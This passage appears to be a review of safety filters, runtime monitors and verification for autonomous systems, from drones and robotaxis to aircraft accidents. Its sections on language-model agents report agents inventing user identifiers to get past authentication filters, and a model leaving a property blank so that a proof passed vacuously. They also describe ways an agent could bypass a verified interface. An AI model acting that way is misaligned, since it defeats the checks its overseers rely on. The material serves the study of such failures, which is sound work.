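In 104 hours of simulated flight covering about 1,505 kilometres, the safe controller took over 109 times. The untrusted controllers were in control more than 96% of the time, so the filter reduced performance only slightly. But the drone crashed 34 times, about once every three hours. Before each crash, the decision module had triggered the switch, but the computer ran the safe controller too late. Roughly a quarter to a third of takeovers therefore failed, depending on whether the 109 includes the crashes.

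The safety theorem assumed that the safe controller would run on schedule, which is Sha's timeliness requirement. The researchers used an ordinary operating system's timers and left a real-time operating system for later work. Such a system is designed to run programs on schedule and might well have prevented the crashes. A human safety pilot would have had a hard time too. Takeovers were frequent enough to matter, but they were needed only about once an hour, so the pilot's attention could drift between them.

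Automatic ground-collision avoidance on fighter aircraft also waits until late to take over from an untrusted controller, in this case the pilot. It has saved pilots' lives in service.

### Shields for systems that learn

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest reward. The errors can be dangerous if the program controls a real machine, and it can learn from a penalty for crashing only after it has crashed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a filter, called a shield, that prevents unsafe actions during and after learning. The shield either gives the program a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

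An algorithm computes the shield in advance by treating safety as a game between the system and its surroundings. On each turn, the surroundings produce an observation and the system chooses an action. The algorithm finds every state from which the surroundings could cause a violation of the specification no matter what the system does. The shield blocks any action that might lead to one of these states.

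One example is a water tank that must never run dry or overflow. A controller opens and closes the inlet valve, but must wait at least three time steps between changes. If it closes the valve when the water is low, the tank can run dry before the valve can be opened again, so an alarm that sounds only when the tank is empty would come too late. The game for this tank had 602 states, and the computer produced the shield in less than a second.

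Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield forbids an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the shield's model. They also tested shields in simulation on robots in grid worlds, a car driving around a block, a submarine video game and the water tank. The car learned faster with a shield and never crashed, whereas without one it was still crashing at the end of its training. In the submarine game, the shield prevented every violation without changing the learner's performance.

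The shields had unusually good information in these tests. In the grid worlds, they had an exact model of their surroundings. In the submarine game, the learner saw only the screen, while the shield read the depth and oxygen supply directly from the simulator. A shield on a real submarine would have to rely on instruments that can be wrong.

The calculation also counts it as a win for the system when the environment does something the model rules out, because the shield has to work only in environments that fit the model. In the published construction, the shield permits every action from that point on. An engineer using a shield on a real machine would want it to stop the machine instead.

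### What a filter cannot enforce

Rushby explains that monitoring can guarantee that nothing bad happens, but not that something good eventually does. Even a perfect filter can only keep a cart from hitting a wall, not make it reach its destination, and a filter that blocked every command would be perfectly safe but useless. If an action has a deadline, a monitor can detect that it has not happened, as with the Airbus fuel pumps, but detecting that the pumps have not run does not transfer the fuel.

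This limitation is often tolerable for vehicles and robots, because the filter can brake, hover or choose a slightly different command, and the task can continue. An AI agent that works with software may have no obvious equivalent of braking. If the filter refuses a request, the agent still has the same goal and a reason to try another route.

### Rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by requesting tools, such as one that reads a file or issues a refund. A filter can check each request against a set of rules before the tool runs. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies related to writing, verifying and enforcing such rules. They report these results for four systems:

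| System | How it intervenes | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Blocks, logs or redirects actions that trigger a rule | Prevented over 90% of unsafe runs by coding agents and all hazardous actions by embodied agents |
| Agent-C | Makes the model generate a permitted request instead of a forbidden one | Raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% |
| ProbGuard | Warns when the agent's recent behaviour makes a violation likely | Reduced unsafe behaviour by household agents by 65%, with 80% of tasks completed |
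| LlamaFirewall | Looks for attacks, misaligned reasoning and insecure code | Reduced successful attacks by 90%, to 1.75% |

A score of 100% means that the agent obeyed the rules as written in the situations the researchers tested, but those rules may not have covered everything dangerous. LlamaFirewall's 1.75% is less reassuring than it looks, because about one attack in 57 succeeded and an attacker can try more than once.

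ProbGuard can issue a warning instead of blocking an action. In driving tests, it gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds before a violation, without false alarms. That could give a person enough time to intervene, and responding to an alarm is easier than noticing a problem unaided.

All of these systems depend on someone turning a requirement into precise rules. Language models could do this, but Dantas and colleagues report poor results from the Planetarium benchmark, which tests whether models can translate descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a formal language for such problems. GPT-4o wrote valid PDDL 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its translations had the right meaning. The best model with additional training for the task reached 34.2%.

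A translation with the wrong meaning can be worse than one that fails outright, because the checking software will accept it. Suppose an agent must confirm a customer's identity before opening an account record. If the formal rule requires only that it confirm the identity at some point, the agent could open the record first and still pass every check.

These percentages may not apply to current agents, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models may do much better. Planetarium tests the translation of planning problems, which is a different task from writing safety rules. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as Very Low, the lowest of four levels, meaning the true figure is likely to be substantially different.

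### Agents that look for another route

Dantas and colleagues describe a study of a filter meant to block unsafe actions by AI agents. The agents ran on two fairly small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, and were tested on τ-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The filter blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The study's term for this is the "verifier tax".

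The main reason was that the agents invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks. When the filter blocked one invented identifier, the agent tried another, so the task got stuck in a loop. Dantas and colleagues suggest that models may have seen few training examples of what to do after a refusal, and that one mistake then leads to more. They present this as a hypothesis that none of the reviewed studies tested.

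The remaining 6% also matters more when an agent tries repeatedly. If an agent makes ten unsafe requests and the filter misses each one with a probability of 6%, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46%, assuming the misses are independent. The chance could be higher if the agent learned from each refusal.

Filters do not necessarily prevent agents from working. Small models may fail many of these tasks without any filter, so the 5% does not show how much of the failure the blocking caused. An incomplete task may also be harmless, and a customer whose request goes unanswered can ask a person for help. Agent-C, by contrast, raised GPT-5's task completion score from 66.1% to 70.6%. It gave the agent a permitted next step, much as the cart's filter reduced the acceleration without stopping the cart.

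Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for the verifier tax as Very Low because it comes from one study of one kind of task, with no confidence interval. Two other benchmarks support the general pattern but don't reproduce the numbers. In one, the best agent completed fewer than 40% of tasks while obeying all the safety constraints, even though no filter blocked its actions. In the other, an agent designed for safety did considerably better than ordinary ones.

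Seven of the review's nine main claims have the same Very Low rating, including those about 100% compliance and ProbGuard's early warnings. The ratings may be generous, because Dantas and colleagues started each claim at High and lowered it for specific weaknesses, while the rating system's guidelines start observational studies at Low. A single reviewer originally selected the studies, and a later check found ten eligible ones that the original search had missed. The review is therefore more useful for identifying how filters can fail than for estimating how often they do.

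### An agent framework with a proof

A filter for an AI agent usually depends on an agent framework, the conventional software that passes a model's requests to its tools. A mistake in the framework could let a forbidden request through. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) set out to prove that a framework obeys its safety policy. They believe theirs is the first proof of this kind.

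The proof assumes nothing about the model's intentions or abilities. It represents the model as an empty procedure that may return any action of a permitted type, so the proof covers both hostile and confused models. When the model requests action a, the framework moves from state s to a new state s′ and produces an event e, such as reading a file. If the framework rejects the request, the event has no effect. A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) defines which steps are acceptable.

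The theorem needs two things to be true:

- In an abstract specification of the framework, every step satisfies the policy, whatever actions the model requests.
- Every step of the implementation corresponds to a step of the specification with the same action and a matching event, and if the specification's step satisfies its policy, so does the implementation's.

Every step of the implementation therefore satisfies the policy. The specification and the implementation start in matching states. Whatever the model requests, the implementation's step has a counterpart in the specification, and because that counterpart is safe, the implementation's step is safe too. The two are then in matching states again, so the same reasoning applies to the next request. Dafny's verifier checked the whole argument.

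Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a deliberately small framework, using an interface with four types of action. The policy lets the agent read files only in its own workspace, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps. When they compiled the verified program into Python and sent it both permitted and forbidden requests, it recorded only permitted events. Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to verify each path through the framework.

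AI models wrote the specification and the proofs, and they could have simply described what the code already did. To reduce this risk, Moon and Varshney hid the code from the model while it wrote the safety properties. For comparison, they also let a model see the code. When the template for the properties did not fit one of the agents, this model left a field blank, which made the rule for that field automatically true because there was nothing for it to apply to. The proof succeeded and passed three automatic quality checks even though the rule protected nothing.

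The guarantee applies to the real world only if every effect the agent can have passes through the checked interface, an assumption Moon and Varshney call "effect exclusivity". The assumption is false if the agent can open a network connection directly, or if an operating system fault gives it another way out. Moon and Varshney cite a Linux vulnerability that went undiscovered for nearly a decade and could give an ordinary program greater privileges. They therefore recommend also running the framework in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the damage from a bypass.

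They also argue that the guarantee does not weaken as models become more capable. This is true of the theorem, which already allows the model to request anything. But a more capable model may bypass the interface more easily, so effect exclusivity could become less reliable even though the proof would still be valid.

The guarantee is also stronger when the interface is narrower. A policy on types of action prevents very little if one of the permitted actions runs any command the model writes, and many coding agents rely on such an action. The theorem would also hold for a framework that rejected every request, because it includes no equivalent of Platzer and Quesel's proof that a train can still make progress.

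The policy also cannot cover whether what an agent writes is truthful, deceptive or manipulative, because it can refer to actions, their arguments, events and the framework's state, but not to the meaning of a message. If an agent has permission to email customers, it can tell one that a refund is on its way when it isn't, and the framework will correctly treat the email as a permitted action. Whoever approves the list of tools therefore has to decide which messages the agent may send without a person reading them first.

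## What tests and operating records can show

The most direct way to find out whether a machine is safe is to run it and count its failures. Unlike a proof, this also tests the assumptions about brakes, sensors and surroundings. But the safer a machine has to be, the longer engineers must run it before the count is good evidence that it is safe enough.

### How long a machine must run without failing

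Suppose a machine fails at random, at a constant rate of p failures per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−pt). To show that the true rate is below p, engineers can choose a test so long that a machine with rate p would have only a 5% chance of passing:

e^(−pt) = 0.05, so t ≈ 3/p

A robot's stop function at PL d must have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing this by testing would take 3 million hours without a failure, which is about 340 years for one robot or four months for 1,000 robots. If one failure occurs during the test, the total rises to about 4.7 million hours.

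The remaining 95% is the "confidence level". It means that a machine with rate p or worse would fail the test at least 95% of the time. It is not the probability that a machine that passed is safe, which also depends on how likely the machine was to be safe before the test.

Aircraft must meet a much stricter target, often stated as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain that this target is less extreme than it sounds, because a system that just meets it still has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

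No test can confirm a very low failure rate in time to be useful. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. If 10,000 copies ran day and night, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear. They added that these systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

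Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by asking what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after t₀ hours without a failure. The probability of surviving another t hours is then:

t₀/(t₀ + t)

So after 1,000 clean hours there is an even chance of another 1,000, and only about one chance in 1,000 of lasting another million.

### Faster tests and repaired faults

Engineers can run tests faster than real operation if the system receives inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculated that, if each test input takes a tenth of a second, a flight controller that handles ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing, because its tests would run no faster than real flight. A system that handles one input a day would need only 1.3 years. Statistical testing is therefore more promising for systems that seldom have to act, such as an emergency shutdown system.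 But testing also requires knowing the right response to each input. Looking back at their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the main doubt was now whether the simulator and the program that marks the answers could be trusted.

Repairing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement can also require impractically long tests. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% over the first six faults. If that trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years. Testing first finds the faults that cause frequent failures and leaves those that rarely cause them. Littlewood and Strigini cite data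 on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a record of failure-free running before the repair may no longer apply.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, the strictest level, but notes that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

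### How a proof can shorten the test

Engineers rarely begin a test knowing nothing about the machine. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, show how evidence from design can be combined with evidence from use. Let q be the probability that the software contains no dangerous fault, and f the probability that it fails on any one flight if it does contain one. The probability of n flights without a failure is:

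q + (1 − q)(1 − f)ⁿ

Only the second term shrinks as flights accumulate. If a proof and careful development justify q = 0.99, the software has at least a 99% chance of never failing, however many flights the fleet makes, a claim that testing alone could not support.

A clean record also raises q, the probability that the software is fault-free. If faulty software would fail on average once in 1,000 flights, it would have a 37% chance of completing 1,000 test flights without a failure, while fault-free software would be certain to. Completing those flights without a failure would therefore raise q from 0.9 to about 0.96.

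Certification can also proceed in stages. An airliner may make only about 1,000 test flights, whereas the Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights by 2014. Rushby and colleagues argue that regulators initially need only enough evidence for the first six months with a few aircraft, rather than for the whole life of the fleet. Those months then supply evidence for the next six with more aircraft. This would explain how aviation can work safely without tests that are impossible to run, although it also means that some of the evidence comes from flights carrying early passengers.

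The weak point is q, because nobody has measured it well. If a development method has succeeded in all of its first ten projects, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives an observer with no prior opinion an 11/12 probability that it will succeed in the next, or about an 8% chance that it will fail. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often properties that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false. Rushby and colleagues suggested asking certifiers to estimate how many out of 100 approved systems would ever fail, but those estimates might not be accurate.

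### How many miles for a driverless car

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) applied the basic calculation to cars. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the fleet's death rate were close to the human one, estimating it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving, with about 96 deaths.

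Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, called the 400-year estimate "just silly" because it assumes a fleet of only 100 cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day for 250 days a year would cover the distance in 14 years. His arithmetic is right, but putting 100,000 cars on public roads amounts to a commercial launch, and Kalra and Paddock were asking what developers could show before launching.

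Prior evidence changes the answer in both directions. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) consider a developer who is 90% sure, before any road tests, that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers. That confidence might come from a simple, verified subsystem that can bring the car to a safe stop. They then make the most pessimistic assumption consistent with this belief. They assume that if the developer is wrong, the car is only slightly worse than a human driver, which would be hard to detect in testing.

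The developer starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the car is much safer than a human driver, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. A car just worse than a human driver would have about a 47% chance of covering 69 million miles without a death, while the much safer car would almost certainly do so. Driving that distance without a death therefore roughly doubles the odds, which is enough to reach 95% confidence. If the developer starts only 10% sure, the car would need to cover 476 million miles without a death, more than Kalra and Paddock calculated for the RAND Corporation.

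A death can undo much of this advantage. Suppose the developer who is 90% sure wants to show a rate of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, a little over a third of the human rate. The same method requires about 190 million miles if there are no deaths, but 3.9 billion if there is one. The pessimistic assumption is now that the developer had believed the car would hardly ever kill anyone, and a death is strong evidence against that belief.

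These calculations also assume that the car and the place it drives stay the same. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death and then moves to another. The developer needs another 19 million miles without a death there if it is 99% sure that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, and 170 million if it is 80% sure. The same figures apply to a new version of the software, and driverless cars receive new versions often.

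Sifakis and Harel (2022), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, argue that simulation and testing are the only realistic way to validate an autonomous system as a whole, because its surroundings are too complicated to model for a proof. That may be true of a robotaxi, in which case any prior confidence high enough to shorten road testing has to come from verified parts, such as the emergency stop, and from evidence that those parts can handle failures in the rest of the system.

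### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has by now driven far enough to compare some kinds of crash. It runs about 4,000 robotaxis in US cities with nobody in the driver's seat. The two most recent analyses are the company's own and one from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers:

| | Waymo's analysis | IIHS study |
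|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021–2024 |
| Cities | Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix, San Francisco | Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix, San Francisco |
| Human comparison | Police reports and mileage from the same areas, adjusted for unreported crashes | 222 billion miles in the same areas and years |
| Crashes with an injury | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |

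Waymo counts every crash its cars were involved in, whoever was at fault. It reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 1,030 expected crashes and 185 actual ones, a gap too large to be chance.

Waymo reports a 95% reduction in crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* gives the difference as 55 crashes, which implies about three for Waymo's cars and 58 for human drivers. With only three crashes, random variation means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Even 85% would be a large improvement, if the human benchmark is right.

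Deaths are even rarer. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would only just be distinguishable from average driving. Clubic reports that Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

Human drivers often don't report minor crashes, while Waymo has to report any contact to the federal road safety regulator. Waymo therefore applies a 32% correction to the human benchmark for injury crashes. Without this correction, the reduction would still be roughly 75%, down from 82%.

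The IIHS researchers dealt with the same problem by removing minor crashes from the robotaxi figures. They read 736 federal reports on automated-vehicle crashes and judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22% of the crashes, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. On that basis, TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives Waymo's rate as 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% below the human rate of 4.06. The researchers could have misjudged individual crashes, but if they had counted twice as many Waymo crashes, its rate would still be 37% below the human one.

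Waymo's results differ widely between cities. Its crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though from a small sample. A company that expands into new cities therefore cannot assume that its average will hold there. Zhao and colleagues modelled this situation. So far Waymo's overall results have been fairly stable as its mileage has grown. An earlier Waymo analysis, accepted by a journal, found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians over 56.7 million miles. The latest figure, over nearly five times the distance, is 93%.

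The IIHS study is a useful check because its authors do not work for Waymo. But it relied on Waymo volunteering its driverless mileage, and the miles it covers probably overlap with those in Waymo's analysis. Other robotaxi companies do not have to publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. David Harkey, the institute's president, said the current reporting system was not good enough to monitor a large-scale expansion.

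### Criticism of the robotaxi figures

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports an objection to the comparison group, which includes cars of all ages and some distracted drivers. Critics say that comparing this group with new cars full of expensive sensors mainly shows that automatic emergency braking works. The objection matters for judging whether Waymo's software drives better than an attentive person in a modern car, which neither analysis measured. A city deciding whether to allow robotaxis has less reason to worry about it, because the robotaxis would replace the city's current drivers.

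According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate dashboards can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. Federal records list 797 Waymo crashes in six months, but these include any contact with a vehicle, person or object, so the total is a poor measure of danger without the details of each crash.

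Missing details can also cause errors in a careful analysis. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether to allow a car's planned movement. The monitor can fail by missing a danger or by intervening for no reason. If the log records only that it failed four times, an assessor has to guess how many failures were of each kind. They show that even an assessor who tries to guess cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

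The record is also limited to its operating domain. Waymo's benchmarks cover surface streets, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Within that domain, the crash rate measures the whole service, including the software, the sensors, the maintenance, the choice of streets and the remote staff who assist the cars on request. It is good evidence that a car does not need a driver inside watching the road, but it cannot show how much of the improvement came from verification before release.

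### Driverless metros

Metros have run without drivers for much longer. Kobe in Japan opened a driverless line in 1981 and Lille in France followed in 1983. By 2018 the International Association of Public Transport (UITP), which represents operators and manufacturers, counted more than 1,000 kilometres of fully automated metro line worldwide.

Serious collisions on these lines have been rare, but in 1993 an automated train in Osaka failed to stop at the end of the line and hit the buffers, injuring more than 200 people. Collisions are also rare on well-signalled metros with drivers, so only a very long record could reveal a difference between the two. UITP counts track, but a proper comparison would need passenger journeys or train-kilometres, with accidents classified the same way on both kinds of line.

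People falling or jumping onto the track are a more frequent cause of death, and many driverless lines guard against this with platform-edge doors that open only when a train is in place. These doors would protect passengers equally well if the train had a driver, so a lower death rate on driverless lines may be due to the doors rather than the automation. Comparing one line before and after conversion does not solve this problem. When Paris converted Line 1 to driverless operation in 2011 and 2012, it had just installed platform doors, so any later drop in accidents could have come from either change.

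The long record of driverless metros shows that a train on a closed track, with staff in a control room, can be acceptably safe without anyone at the front. It doesn't show the same for a tram in a busy street, which lacks that protection even though it has the same brakes and motors.

### Automated insulin delivery

Automated insulin systems, unlike metros and robotaxis, have been tested in a randomised trial. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to lower their blood sugar, but too much can make them lose consciousness. An automated system reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjusts an insulin pump.

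In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, Brown and colleagues (2019) gave 112 people an automated system called Control-IQ and 56 others a pump and sensor without the automation. The share of time that blood sugar was in the target range rose from 61% to 71% in the automated group and stayed at 59% in the other. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers found that the automation added about 2.6 hours a day in the target range. Because they had assigned people to the groups at random, they could attribute this improvement to the system.

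The trial was a much weaker test of rare harm. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low blood sugar, but 112 people over six months amount to 56 years of use, so the 3/p rule excludes only rates above about five episodes per 100 years. One person in the automated group developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin, after the tube that delivers it failed. No dosing algorithm could have corrected that, because the insulin was not getting through.

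*One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* (Breton and Kovatchev, 2021) analyzed data uploaded from the pumps of 9,010 users. Time in range rose from 64% to 74%, about the same improvement as in the trial. The study compared users with their own earlier records, had no separate control group, and left out anyone who gave up on the system. Both authors had also helped to develop the technology. The result is more convincing because it agrees with the trial.

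Control-IQ reduces or stops insulin when it predicts low blood sugar, and it can give at most one automatic correction dose an hour, set at 60% of the calculated amount. These restrictions limit the harm from a wrong sensor reading, but they also make the system too slow to handle a meal by itself, so users still have to tell it what they are about to eat. The system has taken over the constant monitoring of blood sugar, including at night, but users must still change the tubing, respond to alarms and treat low blood sugar.

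### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

Fighter pilots can fly into the ground because they are disoriented, concentrating on a target or unconscious from a hard turn. The US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system in 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. When a collision is about to become unavoidable, it takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot.

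The Air Force and Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's manufacturer, credit it with saving more than ten pilots. This figure is a count of rescues, not a crash rate, and it comes from the organisations that bought and made the system. Counting a rescue also requires judging what would have happened without the system, since a conscious pilot might have pulled up a moment later. Salako and Muhammad point out the same difficulty with cars, where a safe outcome after a monitor brakes doesn't prove that braking was necessary.

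The cases of unconscious pilots are much stronger evidence. In 2016 a student pilot in Arizona passed out during a turn, and his aircraft was diving at supersonic speed when the system recovered it. His instructor, monitoring from another aircraft, had noticed the danger and was shouting at him over the radio to pull up, but could not take control of the aircraft as the automatic system did.

The system has advantages that few others share. The ground doesn't move, engineers can map it in advance, and pulling up is nearly always the right response. The system adds protection to an aircraft that a pilot is still flying, so its record does not show that the aircraft would be safe without a pilot.

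### Injuries from industrial robots

Factory robots have worked without constant human attention for decades, usually behind fences. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched government records of workplace deaths and found 41 that involved robots. Of these deaths, 83% involved stationary robots, and 78% occurred when a robot moving under its own power struck the worker.

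Forty-one deaths in 26 years is a small number, but a death rate cannbe calculated from it because the records do not show how many hours people spent near robots. A keyword search can also miss a death if the report never mentions a robot. There is no comparison group of workers who did the same jobs without robots. Automation may have prevented other deaths by moving people away from presses, furnaces and welding equipment.

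The circumstances of the deaths are more useful than the total. Many of the workers were doing maintenance, which often requires going inside the fence that protects people during normal production. They may also need the robot powered to find a fault or test a repair. A gate switch that stops the robot whenever someone enters would protect them, but it would also prevent some of this work, giving them a reason to bypass it. Designers can provide a slow mode in which the robot moves only while the worker holds down a switch. If they analyse only normal production, they will miss the task that most often puts a person within the robot's reach.

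## What accident investigations found

Government records of robot deaths show what the workers were doing, but seldom why the protection failed. Accident investigators can determine why, sometimes timing events to a fraction of a second. The useful questions about each of the five cases below are what limit or assumption the designers built in, what happened, what a person could have done, and what changed afterwards.

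### A radiotherapy machine without its interlocks

The Therac-25 treated cancer patients with either a weak electron beam, which magnets spread over the treatment area, or X-rays, which it produced by firing a far more intense beam at a metal foil. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. The main danger was that the intense beam would reach a patient with no foil in its path.

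Two models that preceded the Therac-25 were operated by hand, and software only made them more convenient to use. According to *System Safety*, the manufacturer gave software complete control of the Therac-25 and removed many of the hardware interlocks, so safety depended almost entirely on the program. Yet *The Therac-25 Incidents* reports that the first safety analysis did not include the software.

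The machine treated thousands of patients without trouble starting in 1983, according to Hackaday (2015). Leveson reports in *Medical Devices* that it then massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. Lecture slides by Feitelson attribute the overdoses to race conditions, in which a program's result depends on the timing of events. In one case, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly changed the setting to electrons. The machine moved the metal out of the way but left the beam at its X-ray strength.

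The operator was in another room and saw only an error message. *Example of Therac-25* says the operator assumed the patient had received no dose and repeated the treatment. BTW Media notes that the console could report little or no dose after a massive one and prompt the operator to proceed. Watching the console closely could not have prevented the first overdose, and what it displayed made another more likely.

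*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes one of the changes the manufacturer announced in February 1987, a hardware circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and stops the beam after a single pulse. The circuit works whatever caused the excess radiation. The protection is weaker if the backup shares the software's faults, and *The Therac-25*, Leveson's retrospective 30 years on, warns that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

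No authority officially investigated these accidents. Leveson and Turner reconstructed them from regulators' files, letters and lawsuit depositions, and could not get full information about how the manufacturer developed the software.

### An airliner that could not brake

After landing, an airliner raises wing panels called ground spoilers to destroy lift and uses thrust reversers to direct engine thrust forwards. Both are dangerous in flight. In 1991, a thrust reverser deployed in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767, causing a crash that killed all 223 people on board.

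The Airbus A320 had built-in limits to prevent this, even if the pilots had selected the devices. Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the conditions:

- the spoilers needed a load of at least 6,300 kg on each main landing gear leg, or wheels on both legs turning at more than 72 knots;
- the reversers needed the load on both legs;
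- the wheel brakes, in their normal mode, needed the wheels on both legs to be turning fast enough.

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa Flight 2904 approached Warsaw as a storm front crossed the airport. The tower had warned the crew of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so they flew faster than usual, as the flight manual instructed. The wind had also become a strong tailwind. The right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the left touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The spoilers and reversers deployed only then, and the wheel brakes took about four seconds more to take effect on the flooded surface. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots (133 km/h), hit an embankment 90 metres further on and caught fire. One pilot and one passenger died, and 51 other people were seriously injured.

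The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the delay's effect. Between the left leg's touchdown and the end of the runway, the aircraft slowed from 154 to 72 knots over 1,275 metres, an average deceleration of about 1.9 m/s². At that rate, it would have needed about 2,040 metres to stop from 172 knots, its ground speed just before landing. When the right leg touched down, 2,030 metres of runway remained. If the spoilers and reversers had deployed then, the aircraft would probably have stopped close to the end of the runway and short of the embankment.

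The pilot flying tried the wheel brakes after the first contact, immediately noticed that they did not work and asked his colleague to help. The crew could have bypassed the wheel-speed condition by switching off the anti-skid system, but they would have had to think of it within nine seconds. They had a better opportunity before landing, when abandoning the approach would have avoided the accident. The cockpit displayed the wind and the ground speed, and at 278 feet the aircraft was moving over the ground 21 knots faster than through the air.

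Engineers could let such an aircraft brake sooner by requiring less load on the landing gear, or by accepting a signal from only one leg of it. Either change would also make it easier for a false signal to release the thrust reversers in flight. The choice depends on how often each error, braking late or releasing the reversers in flight, would occur and how serious it would be. Engineers cannot determine this by proving that the software follows its rule.

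### Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added a software function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the wing, became too high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from one was enough to activate MCAS. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the tail again five seconds later.

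The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed Boeing's hazard analysis in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) and reported that Boeing had rated an unwanted activation as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". In line with official guidance, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the movement and counteract it immediately. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* gives the assumed reaction time as three seconds.

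Boeing tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, but did not simulate a faulty sensor. The test pilots therefore did not get the other warnings that a faulty sensor causes, including a shaking control column and alerts that the two sides' speed and altitude readings differed.

On 29 October 2018, one angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the other. MCAS, an automated flight-control system, pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push, but the last few only partly, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the sensors on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 differed by 59 degrees, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

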